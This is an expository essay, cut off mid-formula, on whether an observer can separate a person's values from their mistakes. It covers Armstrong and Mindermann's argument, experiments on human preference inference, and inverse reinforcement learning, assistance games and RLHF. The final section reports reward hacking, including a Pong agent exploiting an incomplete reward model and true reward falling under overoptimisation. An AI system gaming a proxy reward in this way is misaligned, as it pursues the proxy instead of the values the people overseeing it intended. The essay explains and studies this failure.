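Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider an observer who knows nothing about how a person gets from values to actions. They call this process, with all its biases and errors, a *planner*. Formally, a planner p takes a reward function R and returns a policy π. A planner-reward pair (p, R) is compatible with her behaviour if p(R) = π. Three very different pairs are compatible with always ordering salad rather than a burger:

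| Planner | Reward for salad | Reward for burger | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the option with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Salad |
| Anti-rational: takes the option with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Salad |
| Fixed: orders salad whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | Salad |

Any reward is compatible with any behaviour, because there is always a planner that produces that behaviour regardless of the reward.

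Watching her in more situations can't solve this problem. Her choices from a new canteen menu might show whether she prefers soup or curry, but a rational woman who likes salad and an anti-rational one who hates it would behave identically with every menu. If each option's reward can be anywhere from −1 to 1, an assistant who acts on the wrong pair could pick an option worth −1 over one worth 1, which is the largest possible loss, 2. Tossing a coin limits his expected loss to 1, and without further assumptions no strategy can guarantee a smaller one.

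### Does it help to prefer the simplest explanation?

Many theories fit any finite set of data, and scientists usually prefer the simpler ones, a principle known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this principle doesn't help separate values from mistakes. They measure complexity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something.

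Applying the planner to the reward in any compatible pair reproduces the woman's behaviour, so no pair can be much shorter than the shortest program for that behaviour. If that program takes a million bits, the fixed planner with zero reward takes perhaps 1,000,100, because it needs only the same program plus an instruction to ignore the reward. It is therefore among the simplest compatible pairs, even though it implies that she wants nothing.

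Another pair is nearly as short. Its reward is 1 for whatever she actually does and 0 for anything else, and its planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, so none of her actions count as mistakes.

If the true pair (p, R) fits her behaviour, so does its mirror image (−p, −R), where −p treats every reward as p would treat its negative. It takes only a couple of extra minus signs to write down, but an assistant who believed it would try to give her the opposite of what she wants.

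Armstrong and Mindermann argue that any pair people would find reasonable is much longer than these, because it must specify how large each bias is in every situation. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable pair would have to account for why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake, and sometimes change their minds. This suggests that a reasonable pair contains information that her behaviour does not.

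The argument depends on two main assumptions. The first is a "reasonable" programming language, in which operations such as reversing a sign or finding the largest number are short. No agreed definition of "reasonable" rules out a language in which the true pair is just the character 0. The second is the claim about the length of reasonable pairs, which Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge is a conjecture. They show that the problem would remain if running time counted towards complexity, since the fixed planner takes hardly any longer to run than the behaviour itself.

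### Replies to the simplicity argument

Daniel Kokotajlo has argued that simplicity might be enough after all to identify the true pair of planner and reward. The true pair may be very complex, but its complexity should be compared with that of the shortest program for the behaviour. If a planner and a reward produce the woman's behaviour, that program may consist of those two parts. The fixed planner would then have to contain both of them to reproduce her behaviour, along with its own extra instruction. In the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a theory's probability, so even 100 extra bits would settle the question in favour of the true pair.

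Kokotajlo also thinks the argument proves too much. A physicist could describe the universe with laws that do nothing and initial conditions that list every event in history. This description is barely longer than the simplest one, yet many people are confident that Occam's razor can in principle find the laws of physics.

Armstrong replied that physicists are trying to predict events, which is like trying to find the woman's policy. Even perfect predictions would not determine how to divide that policy into values and mistakes. Kokotajlo answered that physicists also want to know what would have happened under different conditions, which requires separating laws from initial conditions.

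Armstrong also argued that a reasonable pair implies a full list of the woman's biases. The pair must therefore be longer than a program that produces only her behaviour, unless there is a simple way to calculate the biases from the behaviour, and nobody has found one. Kokotajlo objected that this argument begs the question, because the shortest program for the behaviour might already contain the biases.

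Kokotajlo's objection to the conjecture is a good one, because nobody knows what the shortest program for a person's behaviour looks like. It is much weaker against the mirror image, which contains the same planner and the same reward with the signs reversed. The two programs differ in length by a few bits at most, and which one is shorter could depend on the programming language. In physics, it hardly matters which of two theories you use if they differ only by minus signs that cancel out, since they make the same predictions. But an assistant acts on the reward alone, so one given the reversed reward would pursue the opposite of what the person values.

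Kokotajlo suspects that simplicity is not enough, partly because the best theory of a human brain may not divide neatly into one planner and one reward. People would then have to argue about which parts of the brain's workings an assistant should respect and which it should correct.

The observer cannot find out what she wants just by asking her, because speaking is also behaviour. If she says that she would be out running if she were more rational, it seems odd to conclude that she wants to watch television, but the fixed planner can produce those words as easily as any others. To use her statement as evidence, the observer has to assume that she is sincere and knows what she wants.

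An observer could also examine the reasoning inside a person's head. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and believe, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm him by losing and believe, based on his confidence, that his hand is better. If the observer could see that her decision depended on the cards and not on Bob's confidence, he would have good reason to think she wanted the money.

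This works only if he knows what the signals in her head stand for. The brain imaging experiments have a similar limitation. Researchers looked for value signals using utilities they had estimated by assuming that people tend to choose what they value.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that every observer needs *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational, and that observers can't learn these from behaviour alone. *preferences as an instinctive stance* develops this into the view that people attribute preferences to someone to find out what would satisfy her, not to predict what she will do.

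### What more data can settle

If the observer does know how people plan, more varied data can help a lot. Suppose the runner has a friend with the same tastes who cares less about tomorrow, with a γ of 0.5 instead of 0.9. If both simply enjoy running, the friend will also run on 73% of evenings. If they run to feel fit, that feeling must be worth about 2.2 when it comes, since 0.9 × 2.2 is about 2. In advance, it is worth only 1.1 to the friend, which barely makes up for the unpleasant run, so she will run on about 53% of evenings.

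Cao and colleagues prove that an observer can identify the reward up to a constant from the behaviour of two such people, if their discount factors or environments differ in the right way. The constant doesn't matter because it adds the same amount whatever anyone does. But the observer has to know β, both discount factors and the consequences of every action, and the two people must have exactly the same reward. If their discount factors or environments are too similar, small errors in estimates of their behaviour can also cause large errors in the reward.

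Not knowing the discount factors makes this harder. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) shows that an observer who assumes the wrong factors may rule out the true reward. In its simulations, observing many agents who shared a reward but discounted differently narrowed the possible discount factors to a small set. This is encouraging for robots that share a goal, but less so for people, who differ in what they value as well as in how much they discount the future.

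Human discounting causes a further problem. Most of this work assumes that each extra day of delay reduces a reward by the same proportion. The usual psychological formula instead values a reward A after a delay D at A / (1 + kD), which means people can change their minds as a reward gets closer. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of someone with k = 1 deciding whether to join a gym. Joining is worth −1, exercising one step later is worth −16, and the benefits one step after that are worth 30. At the start, she values the plan at −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1, so she joins. Once she has joined, she values exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she goes home without exercising.

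An observer who assumed that she discounted the future consistently would have to conclude that she didn't mind paying for a gym membership she never used. Skalse and Abate prove that even an observer who knows her discount function generally can't learn enough about her reward to work out the best policy for her. "Best" is also ambiguous here, because she wants to exercise when she joins but wants to go home when she gets to the gym.

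Any real model of human planning will be partly wrong. Skalse and Abate found in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) that even a very small error in the model can lead to a very wrong inferred reward, though this result doesn't show how often that happens. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), they also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a more accurate model of people's biases reduced the error in the inferred reward.

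Research from 2025 and 2026 mostly confirms these limits and looks for ways to work within them. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the result on softmax choosers to environments with infinitely many states and actions. Behaviour there still reveals the reward only up to shaping, and it reveals nothing about the reward in situations that never come up. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) adds a constraint that picks out one reward from all those that fit, but the constraint is a convention, and the person's real reward may not satisfy it.

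An observer may not need to know the exact reward. Rawat and Rust describe a 2022 proof that an observer who sees behaviour in sufficiently different environments can find a reward that works in new ones, without fully identifying the true reward. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) takes a similar approach to players who respond to each other, looking for a reward that would lead a player to respond roughly as she does under her real one. Even such a reward can be impossible to find if the observer sees only one fixed pair of strategies.

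Experimenting on a person can sometimes reveal more than watching her. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, consider an observer who, like Collette's participants, sees someone's choices but not her rewards. Suppose she plays two machines that pay out 60% and 40% of the time, and mistakes half of her losses for wins. To her, the machines will seem to pay out 80% and 70% of the time. If she learns by Bayes' rule from what she thinks she sees, she will behave exactly like an unbiased player whose machines really pay out that often, so the observer could never tell the two players apart just by watching.

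Biechy and colleagues then let the observer interfere by making one machine lose many times in a row. An unbiased player will give up on that machine, but a player with a strong *confirmation bias*, who dismisses losses on a machine she already believes in, will keep playing it. They prove that a long enough run of losses lets the observer identify this bias with as little error as he likes, if she is confident enough in the machine to begin with. The test can fail for biases that don't depend on what she believes. For example, if she sometimes mistakes wins for losses but never the reverse, a forced loss looks the same to her as to an unbiased player. The observer also has to know in advance which bias to look for, so the test only distinguishes between two specified planners and does not solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem.

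Another kind of extra data comes from tasks where the observer already knows the reward. Because behaviour alone is not enough, *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes using such tasks to learn how rewards and behaviour are related. For example, an observer could pay someone to win at chess, see what mistakes she makes, and allow for similar mistakes when he watches her do something else. He would still be assuming that she was trying to win, and that she makes the same kinds of mistakes in choosing a job as in playing chess.

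## What people assume about others' rationality, and whether it solves the problem

The proof that an observer cannot tell values from mistakes by behaviour alone applies to people as well as machines. Yet when a friend orders salad every day, people conclude that she likes salad or is watching her weight, and hardly anyone suspects that she hates it and keeps ordering it by mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann raise this puzzle themselves, noting that different people's judgements about someone's preferences and irrationality are often correlated.

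Her order is exactly as probable if she likes salad and chooses well as if she hates salad and chooses badly, so by Bayes' rule it doesn't change the odds between the two explanations. An observer who starts at 1,000 to 1 in favour of the first will still be at 1,000 to 1 after a year of lunches, and one who starts at even odds will stay there. Two observers who have seen only her orders will therefore agree only if they agreed at the start.

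People may agree about what someone values because they all expect others to act fairly efficiently, or because each uses their own mind as a model of everyone else's. They may also have better evidence than choices, such as what others say and how they look. Or they may all be making the same mistake. Several of these explanations could be true at once.

### Charity and radical interpretation

Philosophers of language have a similar problem. If a man who speaks an unknown language says the same word whenever it rains, the word may mean "rain", or it may mean "sunshine" and he is always wrong about the weather. What he says depends on both his meanings and his beliefs, much as a choice depends on both a person's values and their planner.

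Donald Davidson, building on W. V. Quine, answered that an interpreter must assume the speaker is right about most things, judged by the interpreter's own beliefs. This is the *principle of charity*, and Davidson thought we couldn't understand anyone without it. According to *A New Approach to Charity*, his basic evidence was which sentences a speaker accepts as true.

Lewis (1974), in *Radical interpretation*, posed the problem for desires as well. His interpreter knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including what would have happened under other conditions, and has to work out from these facts what Karl believes, wants and means. The interpreter knows far more than Karl's policy, because he also knows everything that physically happens inside Karl's head, but Lewis still gives him principles to work with.

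In the terms of the proof, the *rationalization principle* restricts the planner, and Lewis's version of charity restricts the reward. The rationalization principle requires Karl's beliefs and desires to make sense of what he does. This rules out a Karl who reliably does what he least wants, but allows one whose only desire at any moment is to do whatever he is doing. Charity rules out this second Karl because it requires Karl to want roughly what the interpreter would have wanted in his place.

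Even with such principles, more than one interpretation may remain possible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* describes the view that there is never a single correct way to determine what someone means and believes.

What an observer infers also depends on how strictly they apply charity. The philosopher Paul Thagard and the psychologist Richard Nisbett distinguish five levels of strictness, from not assuming in advance that people are irrational to never interpreting them as irrational. The strictest level makes values easy to infer, but the inferences are often wrong. Evans and colleagues give the example of someone who smokes every day, wishes to quit and regrets smoking. An observer who never attributes mistakes to people has to conclude that this person prefers to smoke.

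Daniel Dennett's *intentional stance* uses similar assumptions for prediction. An observer treats something as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and expects it to act accordingly. This works well for a strong Go program, which has no personal history or feelings to consider. But predicting something's behavior well does not necessarily reveal what would be good for it.

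### Which mistakes people allow for

Evans and colleagues tested whether people assume that a person's choices show what he prefers. They showed participants a map with a vegetarian café and two branches of a donut shop. In one version, a man takes the shortest route to the café, but passes a donut shop on the way and eats at the donut shop instead. In the other, he takes a longer route that avoids that shop and reaches the café. Someone who discounts the future like the gym member in the previous section might do either, depending on whether he foresees the temptation.

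In the first experiment, 120 people had already seen the man go to the café twice. They rated explanations in which he gave in to temptation or took the detour to avoid it higher than alternatives such as wanting variety or enjoying a long walk.

But the earlier visits had shown participants what he liked. In a second experiment, participants knew nothing about his tastes and could not assume he knew which places were open. Thirty-one people explained the first route in their own words, and 40 explained the second. They mentioned false beliefs and ordinary preferences more often than temptation. They suggested, for example, that he might not have known about the closer donut shop, or might have liked the second one better. People may recognise weakness of will most readily when they already know what someone wants, but the results may also have differed because participants wrote explanations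 instead of rating them.

In a third experiment, 50 people saw the man eat donuts twice and take the long route to the café once. Of these, 54% said he preferred the café, close to the 59% probability that Evans and colleagues' model gave. This is good evidence that people don't simply count visits, because most would then have said he preferred donuts. But people who had seen the same three trips were almost evenly split about what he liked, so it is easy to overstate how much people agree.

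Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021) studied a wider range of errors in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*. In their first experiment, 18 people watched an agent look for one of three gems in a maze where each key could open only one door. In one video, the agent had one key but needed more to reach the red gem. It used the key on the first door and got stuck at the second. Participants recognised that the agent wanted the red gem as soon as it opened the first door, even though they could see it would never get there.

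At that point, a standard softmax model's inference shifted towards the yellow gem, because it was the only gem the agent could still reach. The softmax model assumes that the agent has considered every possible route and makes only random slips. Alanqary and colleagues' model instead assumes that the agent plans a few steps at a time. Its goal inferences had a correlation of 0.87 with people's across all the videos.

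In the second experiment, an agent stacked lettered blocks to spell one of five words, and 27 people judged which word it intended. When it spelled "paer", people understood that it meant "pear". The softmax model favoured words like "reap", which takes fewer moves to reach from "paer". The full model, which also allows for misspellings, reached a correlation of 0.86 with people's judgments. However, models that allow only for random slips did slightly better on the maze videos where the agent took a few false steps.

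The researchers also asked participants whether the last two videos they saw contained a mistake. When there was one, people noticed it 81% of the time in the maze and 70% of the time with the blocks. But they correctly identified mistaken actions only 20% of the time. People can apparently work out someone's goal without being able to explain what went wrong.

These experiments show that people allow for more than random noise. They don't show how people rule out the mirror image, because participants knew that the agent was trying to reach one of three gems or spell one of five words. Since avoiding the red gem wasn't one of the possible goals, participants could only interpret a wasted key as a failed attempt to get something.

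### Do people expect too much of each other?

In *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025) argue that people also overestimate how rational others are, though most of their data concern language models from 2024. Across 9,831 choices between gambles, people's choices correlated only 0.48 with choosing the higher average payoff. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step about what people would choose, its predictions correlated 0.94 with that rule. The same model ranked the candy choices from Jern and colleagues' experiment, and its ranking correlated 0.97 with people's.

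Liu and colleagues conclude that people and language models both assume humans choose more rationally than they do. The candy rankings are weak evidence for this because they fit a softmax rule, which already allows for mistakes, and nobody compared that rule with how people really choose between bags of candy. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that they never asked people to predict choices between the gambles.

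In a more direct test, Faro and Rottenstreich found in 2006 that people expect others to be closer to risk-neutral than they are themselves. If risk neutrality is the rational standard, people overestimate each other's rationality. But someone unsure of a stranger's attitude to risk might also guess near the middle to be safe.

Prediction markets provide a test outside the laboratory. *Crowds Believe in You* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed 6,150 markets on the platform Manifold in which people asked about their own futures, such as whether they would finish a draft by Friday. Other users bet on the answer with play money. The outcomes happened 4.4 percentage points less often than the final prices implied, compared with 0.9 points for markets about outside events.

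The overpricing appeared only after trading began, and it appeared even in markets where the person never traded. It was absent when the question was about something the person would not want, such as a relapse. This pattern would make sense if observers assume that people usually do what they set out to do, though observers might also just hope that people succeed. The error is small. The average final price was about 49%, so the crowd expected roughly half of these things not to happen.

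In other situations, people seem to expect less of others, or at least to be more realistic about them. Chen and colleagues review laboratory studies in which observers' predictions of someone's generosity or test performance were less optimistic and more accurate than the person's own. *The Theory of Mind Utility* (2026) cites evidence that people underestimate how deeply others reason about strategy. People may therefore overestimate others' follow-through while underestimating their strategic reasoning, so there is probably no general tendency to overestimate rationality.

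People also use their own preferences to decide what counts as a mistake. In *Paternalism and Deliberation* (2025), some participants made rules for others who had to choose how many boxes to open. Most rule-makers thought the average chooser would open more boxes than they themselves considered right. They also expected people who deliberated to choose a number closer to the rule-maker's own preference. This is much like Lewis's charity, in that the rule-makers expected better reasoning to make other people more like themselves.

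### One's own mind as the model

If people understand each other by simulation, an observer uses their own decision process as the planner and has to infer only the other person's values. Because observers have similar minds, they should infer similar values.

Lewis later took a step in this direction in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"* (1983), where he says he had stated the problem too individualistically. He adds that his question would have been the right one only if Karl were a unique being. If Karl belongs to a kind, an interpreter can also consider how others of that kind work.

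Sharing someone's biases can even help an observer infer what that person values. Suppose seeing an irrelevant number makes a woman pay too much for a bottle of wine. An observer who has seen the same number may be willing to pay too much as well, so he won't conclude that she has an unusual love of wine. But he may also fail to notice that she overpaid, even if using his own mind as a guide helps him predict what she will do.

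The evidence that people use themselves as a model is mixed. In the risk experiments by Stuchlý and colleagues, people seemed to use themselves as a model for an average person and a cautious one, but there was no detectable sign that they did so for a risk-seeker. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (2025) reports an experiment in which 73 people alternated between making choices and predicting other people's. If they had projected their own preferences, the parameters describing their choices should have correlated with those describing their predictions. None of the eight correlations was significant, and the largest was 0.20.

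A study of this size could easily miss a true correlation of 0.20. The study also tests projection more directly than it tests a shared design, because an observer can use his own decision process to model someone else without using his own preferences.

### Smiles, words and regret

Observers usually see more than choices. The toddlers in the broccoli experiment, for example, saw the experimenter's face as she tasted each food. Suppose an observer thinks the two explanations of his friend's salad are equally likely, and he assumes that people smile nine times as often at food they like as at food they dislike. One smile raises the odds that she likes it to 9 to 1, and a second raises them to 81 to 1.

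Her smiles change the odds only because of what he assumes about smiles. If he thinks a smile is as likely to be a sign of disgust as of pleasure, the odds stay even however often she smiles. He has replaced an assumption about her choices with one about what her smiles mean. This can still be a large improvement, because a single assumption about smiles helps him interpret her choices about food, work and friends, including mistaken ones.

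Regret can do something similar for the smoker. His choices suggest that he values cigarettes, while his wish to quit suggests that at least some of those choices are mistakes. But people's judgments of themselves are not fully reliable either. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which the order of survey questions changed how people described their own values, and other research on how people fail to see their own biases.

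People know things about themselves that observers don't. In Chen and colleagues' markets about people's own behaviour, the person's orders accounted for 38% of the eventual price movement towards the correct outcome, compared with 9% for the creators of markets about outside events. But this shows only that people know more about what they will do. For example, someone can be the best judge of whether she will finish her thesis by Friday and still be unsure how much she wants to finish it.

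### Agreement without truth

In *preferences as an instinctive stance*, Stuart Armstrong argues that a claim about what someone prefers is an interpretation of that person rather than a fact about the world. People instinctively interpret each other, and themselves, in much the same way, so the interpretation feels like something they have observed.

Armstrong also suggests why people predict each other's behaviour so well. It was probably easier for evolution to reuse people's own goals and their understanding of their own rationality to predict others than to build a separate system. Predicting another human by empathy is therefore simple for a human, but it would be complicated for an agent without the same machinery. Such an agent might predict people perfectly and still conclude that they are fully rational, and in his view that conclusion would not be wrong.

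People have also explained the weather by inferring the mental states of gods. "Thor is angry" feels like a simple explanation of thunder, though a full account of Thor's mind would be far more complex than electromagnetism. Whole societies can agree about the mood of a god who does not exist, so agreement about what a friend wants could also reflect how the observers think more than what she actually wants.

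Some disagreements between people also suggest that they can't read mistakes directly off behaviour. If they could, neither their culture nor a short argument should change their judgments much. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations for the same behaviour. They also cite 1974 work by Slovic and Tversky on the *Allais paradox*, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people violate the standard theory of rational choice. Participants disagreed about which answers were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

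This is good evidence that people bring assumptions to what they see, and the proof shows that they have to. But it doesn't follow that the assumptions are false, or that there is no fact of the matter. For example, people tend to see surfaces as if light comes from above, which helps them tell bumps from dents. They can't justify this assumption from a single picture, but it is usually correct, and they can check by touching the surface.

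Touch can check what we see, but it is hard to find a similar check on what we infer about a person's values. Predicting her choices correctly is not enough, because the opposite values, combined with a tendency to choose the worst option, would predict the same choices. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) improved predictions of the models' choices in games by estimating their preferences and decision errors together, but did not establish a unique way to separate the two. If the person agrees with what observers infer about her values, that is some evidence they are right, but she may share their assumptions. Likewise, a thousand observers who agree about her may provide little more evidence than one if they all make the same assumptions.

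Researchers often rely on the same shared judgements. Evans and colleagues evaluated their algorithm by comparing it with people's inferences, and they list finding another standard as a priority for further work. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* suggests that a machine which understood human concepts might only need to be told that a collection of psychology research is roughly true. That could work quite well in practice, but psychologists had to decide which behaviours to call biases, so the machine would inherit their assumptions.

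### What the brain experiments took for granted

The brain experiments could show how people separate values from mistakes only if participants had to do so. The table lists what participants in seven of these experiments knew at the start and what they had to work out.

| Experiment | Given or taken for granted | Visible | Left to infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suzuki and colleagues | The player wants points | Points on offer, his choices and his rewards | How likely he thinks each picture is to pay, and his attitude to risk |
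| Collette and colleagues | How the man ranks the foods, and that he has to learn what the machines give out | His choices | Which foods each machine gives out |
| Charpentier and colleagues (slot machines) | The player knows the valuable colour and always chooses correctly | The machines' odds, his choices and his tokens | Which colour is valuable |
| Kang and colleagues | The demonstrator wants the picture that pays | His choices, and in some blocks his outcomes | Which picture pays, and how predictable he is |
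| Nicolle and colleagues | The partner's answers show what he prefers | Amounts, delays and his earlier answers | His discount rate |
| Garvert and colleagues | The partner's choices show what he prefers | Amounts, delays and his choices | His discount rate |
| Janowski | Todd's bids show what films are worth to him | A short description of him, and how far each guess was from his bid | His taste in films |

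None of these experiments required participants to infer both what the other person valued and whether his choices served those values. Charpentier's participants had to infer the person's goal, and Kang's had to infer his reliability.

Nicolle's experiment comes closer, because the partner was a real person whose questionnaire answers may have included mistakes. Participants had to decide how seriously to take an odd answer while they were still learning how patient he was. But their task was to choose what he would have chosen, and they could do that perfectly without knowing whether he took $12 today because he valued money now or on an impulse he would later regret.

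The dmPFC and vmPFC signals in these studies are therefore evidence about how the brain uses another person's values once it has an idea of how he makes choices, but they provide little evidence about how the brain forms that idea. To study that, researchers could have participants observe a stranger whose tastes and reliability are both unknown, show them signs of regret after some of his choices, and ask them to choose what would be best for him. If he regrets taking the early money, participants who see that choice as a mistake should choose to wait on his behalf, even when they predict that he would take the money again.

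## How human inference compares with machine methods for learning values

A machine that learns what someone values usually needs an assumption about how that person chooses. Most methods use some form of the softmax rule, but they differ in whether they apply it to the person's choices of single actions, their choices of whole routes, or their judgments of what the machine has done.

### Learning from demonstrations

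Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, set out to teach a machine to drive without anyone having to write down what good driving is. They describe each moment of a drive with a list of features, such as whether the car is in the right lane or has just hit another car. They assume that the driver's reward is a weighted sum of these features, with weights the machine doesn't know. The value of any way of driving is then

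value = sum over features of weight × expected discounted total of that feature

If the machine's totals match the driver's, its value matches hers too, whatever the weights are. To match them, the machine looks for weights under which the driver beats every policy it has found so far by the widest margin. It then works out the best policy for those weights, and repeats both steps until the margin is small. In a simulator, two minutes of demonstration were enough for it to learn each of five driving styles, including hitting as many cars as possible.

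This method has no choice rule for the driver. Abbeel and Ng think of her as trying to maximise a reward, though she may not succeed, and they guarantee only that the machine will do about as well as she does. The reversed reward from Armstrong and Mindermann's proof isn't a problem here, because reversing the sign of every weight leaves her totals unchanged. But the machine can't correct her mistakes, so if she drifts between lanes because she is tired, it will learn to drift about as often.

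Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with a prior over rewards and update it after each action. Their choice rule is

P(action a in situation s) is proportional to exp(α × Q*(s, a))

where Q* is the discounted reward she would collect by taking a now and acting perfectly from then on. This is the softmax rule with α in place of β, and α expresses the observer's confidence in her. She may slip, but she has to be trying to get as much reward as possible, and her policy has to stay the same throughout. The man at Collette's slot machines would break the second condition, because he was still learning what the machines gave out.

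*Maximum-entropy* inverse reinforcement learning applies the softmax to whole plans:

P(path) is proportional to exp(total reward of the path)

Suppose two roads leave A for B. One goes straight there and the other forks on the way, giving three equally good routes. Under the action-level rule, a driver picks each road half the time, so the direct route has a probability of 50% and the other two have 25% each. Under the path-level rule, each route has a probability of one third. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prefer the path-level rule because the best route may not be the most probable one under the action-level rule.

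They compared the two models using GPS data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. After learning from about 1,850 trips, the path-level model predicted routes that shared 79% of their distance with the routes the drivers took. The action-level model reached 77%, and a model that always took the fastest route reached 72%. Learning the drivers' preferences therefore improved predictions more than switching from the action-level model to the path-level one.

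### When the person is teaching

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) argues for a setup now called an *assistance game*, in which a person and a robot both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. The robot tries to get her what she wants while it is still unsure what that is. The paper contrasts this with a robot that simply adopts its owner's reward, which would want coffee for itself if its owner wanted coffee in the morning.

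The earlier methods assume that a person acts as she would if no robot were learning from her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that acting this way is not always in her interest. In their example, she values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. She makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 to her and one of each is worth 1, so on her own she would make two staples. The robot would conclude only that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her. If she instead makes one of each, she gives up 0.02, but the robot concludes that she is indifferent and makes 50 of each, which are worth 50 to her, a gain of 4.1.

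Repacholi and Gopnik's experimenter also acted for an observer's benefit when she showed a toddler how much she liked the broccoli. But the ideal solution to an assistance game requires more rationality than the softmax rule does, because the person has to choose the best action over the whole game, taking into account how it affects what the robot believes.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated a robot that learned by the maximum-entropy method, and varied how rational it assumed the person to be. The robot did best when it assumed an intermediate level of rationality. If it assumed the person behaved randomly, it learned nothing from their behaviour. If it assumed near-perfect behaviour, many different rewards predicted the same path, so the person could not show the robot which reward was theirs.

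For years, researchers could solve these games only in small worlds with about ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (2025) extended them to a Minecraft-like world with about 10⁴⁰⁰. However, *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes full planning as too slow while the robot is acting, and gives an exact solution for problems where a single step can resolve the robot's uncertainty. For a repeated version of the game, *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient algorithms that approach about 63% of the reward of the best joint strategy. It also proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share unless RP = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

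### Judging instead of demonstrating

It is hard to show a simulated robot how to do a backflip, but easy to say which of two attempts looks more like one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained a *reward model* on such judgements. Raters compared pairs of clips one or two seconds long, and a neural network learned to give each moment a reward that would explain their answers. Another network then learned to earn as much of this reward as possible. The choice rule was

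P(rater prefers clip 1) = 0.9 × 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂))) + 0.05

where R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards of the two clips. Without the 0.9 and the 0.05, this is the *Bradley–Terry* model, which is the softmax rule for two options with β set to 1. The extra terms assume that raters answer at random 10% of the time, so even a hopeless clip wins 5% of its comparisons. Under the plain softmax, the chance of choosing the worse option would fall towards zero as the gap grew.

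The backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of the researchers' time. On standard robot tasks, training with 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as training on the true reward. Results on Atari games were more mixed, even with 5,500 comparisons.

Pairwise judgements have since become central to training language models. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes Bradley–Terry as the basis of the most common objective for reward models, and *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) notes that some newer methods train the language model on the comparisons directly. Researchers also combine comparisons with inverse reinforcement learning. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) presents a method that learns a reward from patients' records, where the reward must score patients who stayed stable higher than those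 who went into shock.

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that every option has one score and that all raters share it. If half the raters love long answers and half hate them equally, their votes cancel out, and the reward model gives long and short answers the same score, as if everyone were indifferent. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that pairwise comparisons can't reveal such groups, and that researchers would need raters to rank at least three answers. It also notes that one person may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which no set of scores can reproduce. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) adds that a comparison doesn't show which quality of an answer decided the rater's choice. For the same reason, Jern's participants treated choices of mixed candy bags as weaker evidence.

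### Why optimisation makes errors matter more

Suppose an observer watches a friend choose between portions of 300 to 600 grams, and she always takes the larger one. He concludes that she values food by weight. This predicts every choice she will make from an ordinary menu, although she likes portions of about 800 grams best and finds anything much bigger unpleasant. If he uses his theory only to guess her order, the error does no harm. If he tells a kitchen to maximise the reward he has inferred, it will serve her the largest portion it can make, even if that is far more than she wants.

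To predict people's choices, a system needs an inferred reward that is accurate for the options people usually face. A system that optimises the inferred reward searches for the option that scores highest, and the more options it can search, the more likely it is to choose one whose inferred reward is too high. Christiano and colleagues saw this in the game Pong. When they collected all the comparisons between clips of play at the start of training, the system sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so its rallies went on forever. The failure wasn't caused by rater mistakes, because a program made the comparisons by picking whichever clip had really scored higher, but the reward model had captured only part of what mattered. The researchers concluded that people need to keep giving feedback as the system's behaviour changes.

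Gao and colleagues measured the effect in 2023 using a large reward model in place of human raters. As the system moved further from its original behaviour, the true reward rose, then stalled or fell. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports a similar decline in methods without a separate reward model.

More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that in a simplified model, the gain in true reward can't be much more than

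σ × √(2 × min(K, ln(pM)))

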